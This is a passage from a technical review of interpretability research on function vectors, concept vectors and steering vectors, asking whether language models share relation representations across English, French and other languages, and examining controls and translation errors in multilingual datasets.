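3. Label each pair 1 if both prompts have the same relation and 0 if not, ignoring their format.
4. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the cosines and the labels.

A small example with two relations in two languages shows what raises the score. Head A responds to the relation, and head B responds mainly to the language.

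| Pair of prompts | Label | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English antonym, French antonym | 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| English plural, French plural | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| English antonym, English plural | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| French antonym, French plural | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| English antonym, French plural | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| French antonym, English plural | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Head A scores 0.83 and head B scores 0. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the cosines, which avoids the problem of a large common part.

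The score can't reach 1, because the labels have only two values and the cosines have many. The maximum is 0.83 in this example and about 0.60 with 1,050 prompts and seven relations, where 14% of the pairs have the same relation. In the 2025 version, which had three relations of this kind, the best head that Opiełka and colleagues found scored 0.75 out of a possible 0.82. No head scored above 0.16 for the relations "previous" and "next", which they tested on familiar lists such as weekdays and on arbitrary sequences of letters or words. The method evidently doesn't find a shared representation for every relation.

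The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the K heads with the highest scores. A function vector is built in the same way from the K heads with the largest causal effects. Opiełka and colleagues compared the two lists of heads and counted how many they had in common:

| Model | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Expected by chance in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
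| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

The last column is calculated from the number of heads in each model. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 100 would share about 10. The highest-ranked heads are almost completely different, and Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the two vectors depend on largely separate mechanisms. That fits the top 20, but the top 100 share at least about three times as many heads as expected by chance, so the mechanisms may be less separate than the top 20 suggest.

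### Do English and French use the same heads?

A head that ranks highly for English prompts could be useless for French ones. To check this in Llama 3.1 70B, Opiełka and colleagues saved head outputs from correct prompts in one format and patched them into scrambled prompts in another. The third column below gives the average increase in the probability of the right answer from patching the most effective head. The last column shows how many of the five most effective heads are also among the five that make up the usual function vector.

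| Outputs from | Patched into | Largest gain | Heads in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 of 5 |
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 of 5 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 of 5 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 of 5 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 of 5 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 of 5 |

Patching activations between English and French prompts identifies most of the usual attention heads in both directions, and a head's output from one language helps the model do the task in the other. This comparison slightly favors agreement because the usual ranking already averages over all three formats, including French. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues compared a ranking based on English antonyms with one that added French and multiple-choice antonyms, and the top 100 heads overlapped by 89%. Some of that overlap was guaranteed because the second ranking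 also included the English prompts.

None of the patches identified a concept-vector head. The outputs of these heads differ by relation, but replacing the output of any one of them does little to restore the answer.

### Antonyms against translation

To test whether the vectors can change an answer, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that contain examples of two different relations. An example on their conference poster has three pairs of antonyms ("rich → poor", "pretty → ugly", "funny → boring"), then two translations ("fast → rapide", "strong → fort") and the query "start". Without intervention, the models tend to follow the more recent relation and translate the query. The researchers then add an antonym vector, scaled by a factor α, at the last token and check whether the English antonym becomes more probable. A successful vector has to produce an antonym in English, because the antonym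 examples are in English.

For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B initially gave a 49% probability to "sa", the first token of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The next table shows the tokens whose probability rose most with each vector and the increase in percentage points.

| Vector extracted from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English antonyms | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
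| French antonyms | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple-choice antonyms | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet". The French function vector therefore transferred the antonym relation, along with something that made the answer French. Scoring only the English word would have missed this transfer. The multiple-choice vector transferred the opening bracket of answers like "(d)". The concept vector made "sweet" more likely whichever of the three formats it was taken from.

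The example favors the method because Opiełka and colleagues chose α and the number of heads using antonym prompts, and chose the settings that worked best on average over the three formats. Across relations, function vectors had a larger effect than concept vectors when both the vector and the examples came from open-ended English. Their effect often shrank when the vectors came from French or multiple-choice prompts, while the smaller effect of concept vectors was more stable.

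Opiełka and colleagues also wrote the competing prompts in Spanish, with Spanish antonyms and Spanish-to-English translations, to check whether "sweet" rose only because a concept vector means "English antonym". Concept vectors from English prompts favoured Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The prompt therefore seems to determine the language in which the vector's relation is expressed. This is good evidence that the model can represent antonymy separately from the output language.

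This result is weaker evidence that the model uses this representation to answer. In 2025 experiments by Opiełka and colleagues, function vectors added to prompts without examples reached about 50% accuracy in the 8B model and 58% in the 70B model, compared with 14% and 2% for concept vectors. A concept vector can apparently strengthen a relation that the examples have already introduced, but it rarely makes the model apply one without examples. A useful control would be to add the concept vector for plurals to the "salty" prompt. If "sweet" still rose, the vectors might only be suppressing the translation.

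### How similar are the English and French vectors?

Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors from open-ended prompts are nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts. Although French is one of the input formats, this result is about question types, not languages. When they measure how strongly vectors group by format, they count open-ended English and open-ended French as the same type.

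The average cosine of 0.90 that they report within a question type in Llama 3.1 70B even suggests that the English and French vectors are close. If the average covers every pair of prompts with the same question type, then 40% of those pairs combine English with French or Spanish. Suppose all the other pairs had a cosine of 1. The cross-language pairs would still have to average 0.75 to produce a mean of 0.90:

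0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.90

This doesn't show that the languages share a vector for each relation, because the average includes both pairs with the same relation and pairs with different relations. The English antonym vector might be as close to the French plural vector as to the French antonym vector.

The 2025 experiments come closer to separating these cases. Function vectors from open-ended prompts grouped by relation in both languages tested, which were English and French for antonyms and English and Spanish for categories. Those from multiple-choice prompts formed a single group, whatever their relation. For concept vectors, Opiełka and colleagues report a mean cosine of 0.8 between languages for the same relation, and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. By this measure, changing the language alters the vector less than changing the question type.

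They also suggested that a similarity of 0.8 was enough for a French concept vector to work as well as an English one, while 0.7 was too low, since multiple-choice vectors had almost no effect. But in the later "salty" example, a multiple-choice concept vector raises "sweet" by 35 points, so there is probably no fixed threshold between the two values. Results from English are also evidence against a fixed threshold. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, moved vectors between eight English templates for each of 12 tasks in six models. After accounting for the task, the cosine between two vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variance in how well they transferred.

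The patching results also show that outputs from one question type can help the model answer the other, even when the two types have nearly perpendicular function vectors. Patching in outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right English answer by up to 0.23, almost the same as the gain from patching English to French.

### Is the language signal French or just foreign?

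The answer "sucré" suggests that the French function vector contains an instruction to answer in French. But vectors from Spanish prompts increased French answers almost as much, even though the competing prompts contained no Spanish. Opiełka and colleagues interpret this as a general signal for translation or a foreign language. The effect was substantial only in the two larger models.

Suppose the vectors are sums of separate parts, with r for the relation, g for "not English", and f and s for French and Spanish:

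French vector = r + g + f

Spanish vector = r + g + s

If f were responsible for "sucré", the Spanish vector should have raised Spanish words instead. If g is responsible, both vectors move the model away from English, and the translation examples in the prompt determine which language it moves to. A signal meaning "translate" would have the same effect, but the French antonym prompts pair French words with French words, so it is less clear why they would produce one.

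To separate g from f, one could replace the English-to-French examples with English-to-German ones and add the French vector. An answer of "süß", German for "sweet", would suggest g, and "sucré" would suggest f. Both could also contribute, in which case both words would become more likely.

A dataset with only English and one other language can't reveal this difference. With only English and French pairs, a researcher would have seen French vectors produce French answers and concluded that the vectors contained French. The Spanish pairs revealed the alternative. For the same reason, a vector that works when moved from Spanish to French may do so partly because both languages differ from English.

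### How much do vectors vary within English?

Some of the difference between English and French vectors may come from the prompts rather than the language. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 when they were extracted from the same data with different types of English prompt.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared function vectors from examples with function vectors from instructions. An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" describes the same relation as a list of countries and their capitals. For each of about 50 tasks, the researchers had Llama 3.1 405B write around 200 instructions and kept the five that worked best for the model under study.

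Ranking the heads requires an uninformative version of each prompt. Shuffling the answers works for prompts with examples, but instructions contain no answers. Davidson and colleagues therefore replaced each instruction with one of three texts of similar length and probability: a string of unrelated tokens, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task. They measured how much each head's average output from the real instructions restored the right answer. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50%.

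The models relied mostly on different attention heads for examples and for instructions. Of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt, 7 were shared in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Chance overlap would be fewer than one head. Heads found with instructions were more useful for building vectors from examples than heads found with examples were for building vectors from instructions. A single mechanism for both kinds of prompt should not produce this asymmetry.

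Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which could mean they contain different information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention.

Opiełka and colleagues found in their patching test that four of the five most effective heads between English and French also belonged to the usual function vector. Davidson and colleagues compared two separate lists of heads in different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they are weak evidence that switching from English to French examples changes less in the model than switching from English examples to an English instruction. A researcher who extracted one language's vector from examples and the other's from an instruction could easily mistake an effect of prompt type for an effect of language.

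The choice of method also matters when comparing examples with instructions. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) revisits this comparison by converting each head's output into vocabulary tokens and looking for heads whose top tokens describe the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for examples and instructions. Patching in the heads' average outputs from either kind of prompt produced similar gains, but patching in outputs from a related task, such as currencies instead of capitals, did not.

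For an English antonym prompt, the top tokens from these heads included "opposite", the Spanish "contrario", and Russian and Vietnamese words with a similar meaning. The heads may therefore represent the relation in a form that isn't specific to English, although Yang and colleagues didn't extract them from prompts in other languages. Their criterion is also lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its ten top tokens is on a list of suitable words in at least 10% of the prompts. For capitals, a word like "cities" is enough, though it could describe the largest city just as well.

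A search of single neurons gave a different result for antonyms. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B on 54 antonym prompts (six words in nine languages). It found no single neuron that encoded the antonym relation in all of them, but many that encoded the language, the word's meaning or a dimension such as size. A shared vector could still exist, because a vector can be spread over many neurons.

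To compare the effects of language and prompt type, one could extract four antonym vectors, one each from English examples, English instructions, French examples and French instructions. If the two example vectors are closer to each other than the two English vectors are, the kind of prompt matters more than the language. Repeating this for plurals would show whether the similarity between the two example vectors comes from the antonym relation or only from the layout. Each vector should also be tested in all four kinds of prompt, because cosine similarity alone doesn't predict which vectors will work.

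## What it shows when an added vector helps in many languages

An added vector can raise accuracy in many languages without encoding a relation. Suppose adding an English vector for "capital of" to French prompts helps a model name more capitals correctly. The vector may have supplied the relation, or it may have supplied a more general signal, such as to recall a fact or answer immediately, while the French prompt supplied the relation. Adding any vector of the same size might also have helped.

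There is a serious possibility that the added vector carries a general signal rather than one specific to the relation. Lu and colleagues averaged activations over ten relations and several languages, and adding the result to non-English prompts raised accuracy from 20.1% to 39.4%. Vectors for single relations did about as well. In one experiment on maths questions, even random vectors produced more than a quarter of the gain.

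### One translation vector and ten target languages

Laiyk and colleagues extracted three translation vectors, one each from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs. They did this in three models with two to three billion parameters: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya. They then tested the vectors on 120 other English words and ten target languages, seven of which had not supplied any of the vectors. Because activations get longer from layer to layer, they scaled each vector v to the length of the activation h:

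h′ = h + α × |h| × v / |v|

The test prompt has no examples and is the same for every target language. Only one token can rank first, so accuracy in ten languages would make little sense as a measure. Instead, the researchers recorded how far the first token of each correct translation rose in the model's ranking of its whole vocabulary.

The vectors moved the correct translations up in all ten languages, mostly when added in the middle layers. The translations rose most in Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, where they had started lowest.

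As Laiyk and colleagues acknowledge, a change in rank is weak evidence of whether the model would produce the word. A token that rises from 10,000th to 5,000th place is still far from the top, yet such tokens dominate the average. If nine other tokens rise from second to first, the mean improvement across all ten is about 501 places, nearly all of it from the token now in 5,000th place.

Some of the improvement could come from merely scrambling the token ranking, which would pull every token towards the middle on average and so raise those near the bottom. But scrambling wouldn't favour correct translations over other words, as the vectors did. For "password", the probability of the Spanish "contraseña" rose by 21 percentage points in Llama, and the Chinese and Czech words for "password" gained about half a point each.

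The signal may be broader than translation, though. In Gemma, the tokens that gained most for "spoon" start with "spoon" itself and include "ladle", "teaspoon" and "fork" along with Russian, Chinese and Portuguese words for "spoon". A vector that meant "give a related word in any language" would produce much the same list. Adding a synonym vector of the same length would test this. If the foreign words rose just as much, the effect wouldn't be specific to translation.

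The three vectors also came from mostly the same heads. Of the ten top-ranked heads for each translation direction, eight were common to all directions in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya. Llama has 672 heads, so random lists of ten would rarely share even one. But these heads may help with any in-context task, like those of Todd and colleagues. Comparing them with the top-ranked heads for antonyms would show how many are specific to translation.

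Laiyk and colleagues also tested what happens without the vector's direction. They removed it from the activations at one layer:

h̃ = h − α × (h · u) × u

where u is the vector scaled to length 1. With α = 1, nothing of h remains along u. Correct translations then fell in the ranking, including in languages that hadn't supplied the vector. Accuracy on 11 standard benchmarks hardly changed, and the largest drop was three points, on yes/no reading questions in Gemma.

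This is good evidence that the models use the direction when they translate, but weaker evidence that they use it only for translation, because the two measures differ so much in sensitivity. A change too small to alter any multiple-choice answer can still move a token hundreds of places in the ranking. The benchmarks also don't include word-pair tasks, so removing the direction might harm performance on antonyms just as much.

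### Why a French translation vector isn't limited to French

The procedure for choosing heads may explain much of this result. In the shuffled prompts used to rank the heads, words no longer appear next to their translations, but every answer is still French. A head that signals "answer in French" adds little because the prompt already shows that, so the ranking favours heads that restore the link in meaning between a word and its translation.

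Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, separated these two functions for whole sentences. They took prompts containing five translated sentences and damaged them in two ways. In one version, they replaced the translations with correct translations into a mixture of other languages, which kept the meaning but hid the target language. In the other, they used random sentences in the target language, which kept the language but not the meaning. They then patched head outputs from intact prompts into the damaged ones to find the heads that repaired each kind of damage.

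The experiment covered 20 directions, from English into ten languages and back. In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning had a Jaccard index of 0.13, which means each list shared about 23% of its heads with the other. Chance would give 5%. The two functions mostly use different heads.

Adding vectors from about 1% of each kind of head made the model translate without an instruction about as well as it did with one. The meaning vectors also worked in other translation directions with little loss. Switching off the heads that Lasnier and colleagues had identified damaged translation more than switching off random heads.

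Laiyk and colleagues' vectors probably come mainly from attention heads for meaning, which would explain why vectors built from English–French pairs also promote Russian and Japanese words. That makes the vectors largely independent of the output language. The results don't show whether they are also independent of the input language, because every query was an English word.

The explanation doesn't apply to all function vectors. Opiełka and colleagues also built their French antonym vectors from the attention heads that restored the answer in scrambled prompts, but these vectors made the model answer in French.

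### A general signal to recall facts

Lu and colleagues based their account, in which a model retrieves the answer in English and then translates it, mainly on Llama-3.2-3B, using prompts that state the relation. When they applied the logit lens to Japanese prompts that the model answered correctly, the English answer began to rise around layer 10 of 28. It ranked first on average at layer 21, and the Japanese answer overtook it in the last layers.

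The model didn't reach every correct answer this way. Outside English, it answered 508 of 2,385 prompts correctly, and in 123 of these the top token at layer 21 wasn't the English answer. In 407 of the 1,877 errors, the top token at that layer was the correct English answer, so the model apparently failed to translate it. In the other 1,470, the model hadn't found the English answer by that layer.

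Lu and colleagues built one vector for each kind of error. For failed translations, they first had the model translate the answers directly, with prompts such as "Please translate this word into Spanish. Word: mammal, Translation:". It got 56.1% right, so it could often translate words that it failed to produce when recalling facts. The translation difference vector is

Δ = (mean activation for translation prompts) − (mean activation for fact prompts)

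with both means taken at the last token, over all relations and languages. They added Δ to fact prompts at layer 21. Before the intervention, 39.6% of correct intermediate English answers led to a correct final answer, averaged over the five other languages. Afterwards 67.7% did. Most of the gain remained when they excluded answers with the same spelling in English.

To correct failed recall, they gave the model prompts with five solved examples and averaged the last-token activation at layer 3, again over relations and languages. They doubled this average, the recall vector, and added it at the same layer on prompts without examples. The table gives the model's accuracy on the test facts.

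| Prompt language | No vector | Translation difference vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| All five | 20.1% | 31.5% | 39.4% | 41.2% |
| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

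(The gains that Lu and colleagues give in their summary are slightly different, at 37.6 points for the weakest language and 19.0 on average.)

The recall vector also raised accuracy in English by 11 points. English requires no transfer between languages, so at least part of the vector's effect must be more general. It may make the model answer immediately, as the solved examples do. In Chinese, the model often had the right English answer at layer 21 but never turned it into the right Chinese one, possibly because it began its response with some other word.

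### Why the pooled vector matters

Lu and colleagues also computed a separate recall vector for each relation, and these did about as well as the pooled one. To see what follows, suppose the vector from prompts about relation i is g + rᵢ, where g is a general recall signal and rᵢ is the part specific to that relation. If the ten relation parts are perpendicular and each has length 1, the pooled vector is

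g + (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀) / 10

The pooled vector contains all of g but only a tenth of each relation's part, rᵢ. If the gain came from rᵢ, pooling should have removed most of it, but the pooled vector worked about as well, so the gain must come mainly from g. Lu and colleagues also computed vectors from some of the relations and tested them on the others, and accuracy still rose. The gain in five languages is therefore no evidence for a shared relation direction.

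The result isn't evidence against a shared relation representation either. At layer 3, information about the relation may not have reached the last token yet. When Lu and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the subject and relation words, performance dropped mainly when they did so in layers 10 to 20. They searched for the best recall vector only in layers 0 to 5, so even the relation-specific vectors may have contained very little information about the relation. The same comparison at layer 15 would be more informative.

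The relation still matters to the result, but it seems to come from the prompt, which already states it, and the recall vector apparently helps the model pick it up. At layer 16, the logit lens ranked an English relation word such as "religion" first for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of non-English prompts. Adding the recall vector raised the non-English figure more than giving the model five solved examples did.

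Another experiment by Lu and colleagues provides better evidence that relation processing is shared across languages. They identified the five heads that mattered most for each relation in English. These differed between a book's original language and an animal's class, for example. Switching these heads off lowered accuracy on the non-English prompts that the model had answered correctly, but had little effect on those it had answered incorrectly. After they added the recall vector, the heads became important for the incorrectly answered prompts too.

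A stronger test would be to switch off the animal heads on French prompts about books and the book heads on French prompts about animals. If each set of heads mattered mainly for its own relation, the two languages would share something more specific than a general mechanism for recalling facts.

### How much of the gain a random vector can produce

In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) measured the effect of disturbance directly. Their vectors represent languages rather than relations. Each prompt contained six solved English examples followed by a question in another language. They tried to improve the answers by moving the activations of the English examples towards the language of the question.

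The language vector is the average difference between parallel texts:

v = mean of (activation for the target-language text − activation for the English text)

where each activation is itself an average over all tokens in the text. For each language they tried six layers, four strengths and four sets of token positions, or 96 settings in all. They chose a setting on one set of questions and measured accuracy on another. If no setting helped on the first set, they left the model unchanged.

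The control experiment replaced each language's vector with the vector for the most similar language, the vector for the least similar language, or a random vector. Each replacement was scaled to the length of the original, and the settings were chosen the same way. The scores are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MGSM, a set of maths word problems, averaged over 12 languages.

| Vector | Accuracy | Gain in points |
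|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | |
| Same language as the question | 65.9% | 4.9 |
| Nearest language | 63.6% | 2.6 |
| Random | 62.4% | 1.4 |
| Farthest language | 62.1% | 1.1 |

Comparison with the random vectors reduces the gain attributable to the language direction from 4.9 points to 3.4. The smaller differences in the table are less certain because each language had only 84 test questions. For example, the gap between the nearest-language and random vectors is about 12 questions out of 1,008.

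Random vectors did even better on XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In Llama they produced 2.0 of the 2.9 points gained, and in Qwen2.5-7B 0.5 of 0.7. Kirtane and Huang explain that a search over layers, strengths and positions can find a useful setting even for a random direction. The real vectors also benefited from this search, since their gain on MGSM fell from 4.9 to 2.0 points when the researchers used one setting for all 12 languages.

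A relation vector may also improve answers in a similar language because it contains information about its source language. Adding the language vector of Catalan, the nearest language, raised accuracy on Galician questions from 64.3% to 71.4%, close to the 73.8% with Galician's own vector. So if a vector for the capital-city relation, taken from Catalan prompts, improves answers to Galician prompts, the improvement could come from a Catalan component in the vector rather than from the relation. A test on a distant language such as Chinese is less open to this objection.

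### A test without word pairs

The vectors discussed so far have concerned facts, single words or languages. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* applied function vectors to a task in which the model reads a sentence in English, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and names the emotions it expresses, such as anger, fear or joy. The dataset has no input–output word pairs to translate, and the model can't answer by recalling a fact.

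The researchers chose the heads using a simpler task from Todd and colleagues, in which the answer is a word already in the prompt. For each source language, they then averaged these heads' outputs over emotion prompts with five solved examples. They used the top 20 heads in Qwen3-8B and the top five in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and spread the addition over the layers containing those heads.

There were two kinds of test prompt, both without examples. The clean prompt explains the task and lists the possible emotions. The perturbed prompt leaves out the explanation and puts lists of colours and countries before the emotions, so the model has to work out which list to use. The scores below are macro-F1 scores for Qwen3-8B, out of a maximum of 100. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for each emotion, which account for both missed emotions and false alarms.

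| Prompt | Source of the vector | English | German | Chinese | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No vector | 36.4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| Clean | English | 53.7 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 72.1 |
| Clean | Same language | 53.7 | 41.9 | 43.5 | 62.8 | 74.5 |
| Perturbed | No vector | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Perturbed | English | 48.6 | 38.2 | 41.4 | 51.8 | 58.9 |
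| Perturbed | Same language | 48.6 | 35.6 | 42.2 | 54.0 | 64.6 |

English vectors worked nearly as well as vectors from the language of the sentence, and slightly better on German sentences. The vectors from different languages were also very similar, with cosines of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama.

However, only the sentence changes language in these prompts. In the German test, the instructions, the emotion labels and the model's answers are all in English. The vector might therefore mean little more than "choose a word from the list of emotions". In one example, the model answered a perturbed prompt with "yellow" when no vector was added and "fear" when one was. The model may already have been able to recognize fear, and needed only a cue that the question was about emotions.

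The scoring makes this explanation more plausible. For prompts without examples, the researchers evaluated only the first token the model produced. A model that began its answer with another word would score nothing, even if it named the right emotion next.

Adding a vector helped much less when the test prompt already contained five examples. Across the 25 combinations of source and target language in Qwen, the mean gain was 2.6 points, and scores fell slightly in four. The English vector raised clean scores by an average of 22 points when the prompt had no examples. The examples show both the task and the answer format, so this difference doesn't show which of the two the vector supplies.

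With Llama, the Russian vector gave the best score on perturbed prompts in all five languages. On English sentences, it scored 47.6, compared with 40.9 for the English vector. The Russian vector may simply have been longer and so had a stronger effect, since Russian examples are unlikely to describe the task better for English sentences than English examples do. The researchers added the vectors without scaling them to a common length, so the scores don't separate the effect of a vector's direction from that of its strength.

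One could separate the effect of the task from that of the list of labels by extracting a second vector from the same prompts, with the emotion labels shuffled so that they no longer match the sentences. If this vector worked nearly as well as the original, the original would mainly be supplying the list of labels.

### Controls for a relation vector

Neither the emotion experiments nor those of Laiyk and colleagues included a random vector or a vector for the wrong task as a control. Both controls would be easy to add when testing an English capital vector on French prompts. Suppose the vector is r + g + e, where r is the relation, g is a general recall signal and e is English. The accuracies below are invented to show how the comparison would work.

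| Vector added to French prompts | Contents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 20% |
| Random, same length | No useful signal | 23% |
| English, pooled over many relations | g + e | 35% |
| English capital vector | r + g + e | 50% |
| French capital vector | r + g + f | 55% |

If the effects are additive, 3 of the 30 points gained with the English capital vector come from disturbance, 12 from the general and English parts, and 15 from the relation. The French capital vector shows how well the method can work. All of these vectors need the same length, since otherwise the pooled vector could do worse just because averaging shortened it.

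Adding a vector for a different relation is a more direct test, provided the prompt doesn't state a relation. If the prompt is "La capitale du Royaume-Uni est", a general recall signal alone might be enough to produce the capital. One could instead give the model only "Royaume-Uni →" and add either the English capital vector or the English currency vector. If the capital vector produces "Londres" or "London" and the currency vector produces "livre" or "pound", that signal can't explain the difference, because both vectors contain it.

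The random vector is the weakest of these controls. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 numbers, so the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A random vector therefore has only a small component along any particular direction that later layers respond to. A vector from capital prompts with shuffled answers would be a stricter control, because those prompts have the same words and layout as the original prompts.

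Each control also needs its own search for the best layer and strength. If a researcher tries 96 settings for the capital vector and then uses the best one for the random vector, the comparison favours the capital vector.

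## How translation and tokenization distort the comparison

A French prompt translated from English may contain a mistranslated word, a wrong preposition or a sentence structure copied from English, and the tokenizer may split the French answer into more tokens than the English one. Any of these can change an activation or a score, even if the model processes the relation "capital of" the same way in both languages.

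Bad grammar, wrong answers and longer token sequences mostly make languages seem to share less than they do. Shared spelling, first-token scoring and English sentence structure usually make them seem to share more. Researchers can't rely on these errors to cancel out, because their size depends on the language and the relation.

### Mistranslated and ungrammatical templates

Kassner and colleagues had native speakers of three languages correct mLAMA's machine-translated templates. The speakers also reworded some templates so that mBERT would answer with the right type of word, such as a city instead of a year. The table shows mBERT's accuracy when it could choose any word in its vocabulary, with the number of changed templates in brackets.

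| Language | Machine translation | After corrections | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 18.1% | 19.4% (6) | 20.9% (18) |
| Hindi | 5.4% | 6.2% (14) | 6.2% (1) |
| Japanese | 0.4% | 0.4% (14) | 0.7% (5) |

The gains are small, and machine-translated templates scored only one percentage point higher than X-FACTR's human templates. But the German score is an average over about 40 relations, so if correcting six templates raised it by 1.3 points, those six relations must have gained about 9 points on average. In Japanese, accuracy was already so low that translation errors could hardly reduce it.

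A template can also distort activations without lowering accuracy. A French template ending in "en" works for India ("en Inde") but not for Mexico, which takes "au" ("au Mexique"). The model may still rank Mexico first, but the last-token activation comes from a preposition that doesn't fit the answer.

Correcting the grammar creates a different problem. "Au" shows that the country's name is masculine, so the French activations would vary with the gender of the answer, while the English ones would not. Both versions make the two languages look less alike than they are. KLAR's question format avoids the problem by putting the answer after a colon.

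Translation errors can have a much larger effect on text-generating models. In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich inserted the names into mLAMA's English templates before translating the whole sentences with Google Translate. They had Llama-2-7B rank the right answer against up to 50 wrong ones of the same type. The table shows how often the right answer came first.

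| Language | mLAMA template | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% |
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Danish | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| Vietnamese | 58.7% | 76.5% |
| Indonesian | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Chinese | 2.0% | 5.9% |

Better grammar explains only part of these gains. Google Translate sometimes added information, such as that a title like "The Pianist" is a film. In a second version for the four Slavic languages, GPT-4o-mini had to keep the names from Wikidata and use uniform wording. Czech then gained 3.6 points instead of 9.1, and Croatian lost 5.4. Whole-sentence translation may be better for measuring what a model knows than for comparing activations, since the Czech prompt may contain the word "film" when the English one doesn't.

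The worst error was in mLAMA's Czech template for capitals, which uses "kapitál" (financial capital) instead of "hlavní město" (capital city). Llama-2-7B still ranked the right city first for 52% of countries with this template, compared with 89% after retranslation. Keeping only the facts a model answers correctly therefore does not reliably remove bad prompts, since about half the facts here would pass that filter even though the prompt expresses the wrong relation.

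The effect of such an error depends on the test. A vector from the "kapitál" prompts would probably have a low cosine with the English capital vector, so the languages would appear to share less. But adding the English vector to these prompts could raise accuracy considerably, because it would supply the relation missing from the prompts. Transfer would then look more useful than it is with a correct Czech prompt.

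### Wrong and ambiguous answers in KLAR

Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, inspected KLAR by hand and found wrong answers, translation errors and missing languages. Manev then built a new dataset from KLAR's subjects and relations, checking every answer against Wikidata, or Wikipedia where Wikidata didn't help. It covers seven relations in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Korean and Swedish. KLAR lacks German, Bulgarian and Swedish. Manev translated the entries with DeepL, reviewed each one and compared it with Wikipedia in the target language.

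A wrong answer in the dataset can change which facts pass a correctness filter, and it becomes part of the prompt if a researcher uses the pair as an example in an in-context task. It can't change the cosine similarity between the activations for two questions, because the questions don't contain the answer. A mistranslated subject or relation changes the activations directly. Manev gives no error rate, so it is unclear how much the faults influenced the results of Wang and colleagues.

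Some facts also have several correct answers. The chess player Boris Spassky, for example, was a citizen of the Soviet Union and later of France. A model that names France in one language and the Soviet Union in another is right both times, but looks inconsistent if the dataset lists only one answer. Manev added a separate entry for each valid answer and kept disputed cases, to study which answer a model gives in each language.

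Manev measured these preferences by sampling repeated answers from four models and comparing the answer distributions across languages. The comparison used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The distance averaged 0.13 for capitals, 0.36 for religions, 0.40 for cities of origin and 0.41 for occupations. It varied less between language pairs, from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. A study that includes only capitals will therefore find far more agreement than one that includes only occupations.

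### Shared spelling

Suppose a researcher patches an English activation into a Spanish prompt and the model outputs "Asia". The model could have transferred the relation and answered in Spanish, or it could have copied a finished English answer. Because "Asia" is spelled the same in both languages, the researcher could mistake copying for transfer.

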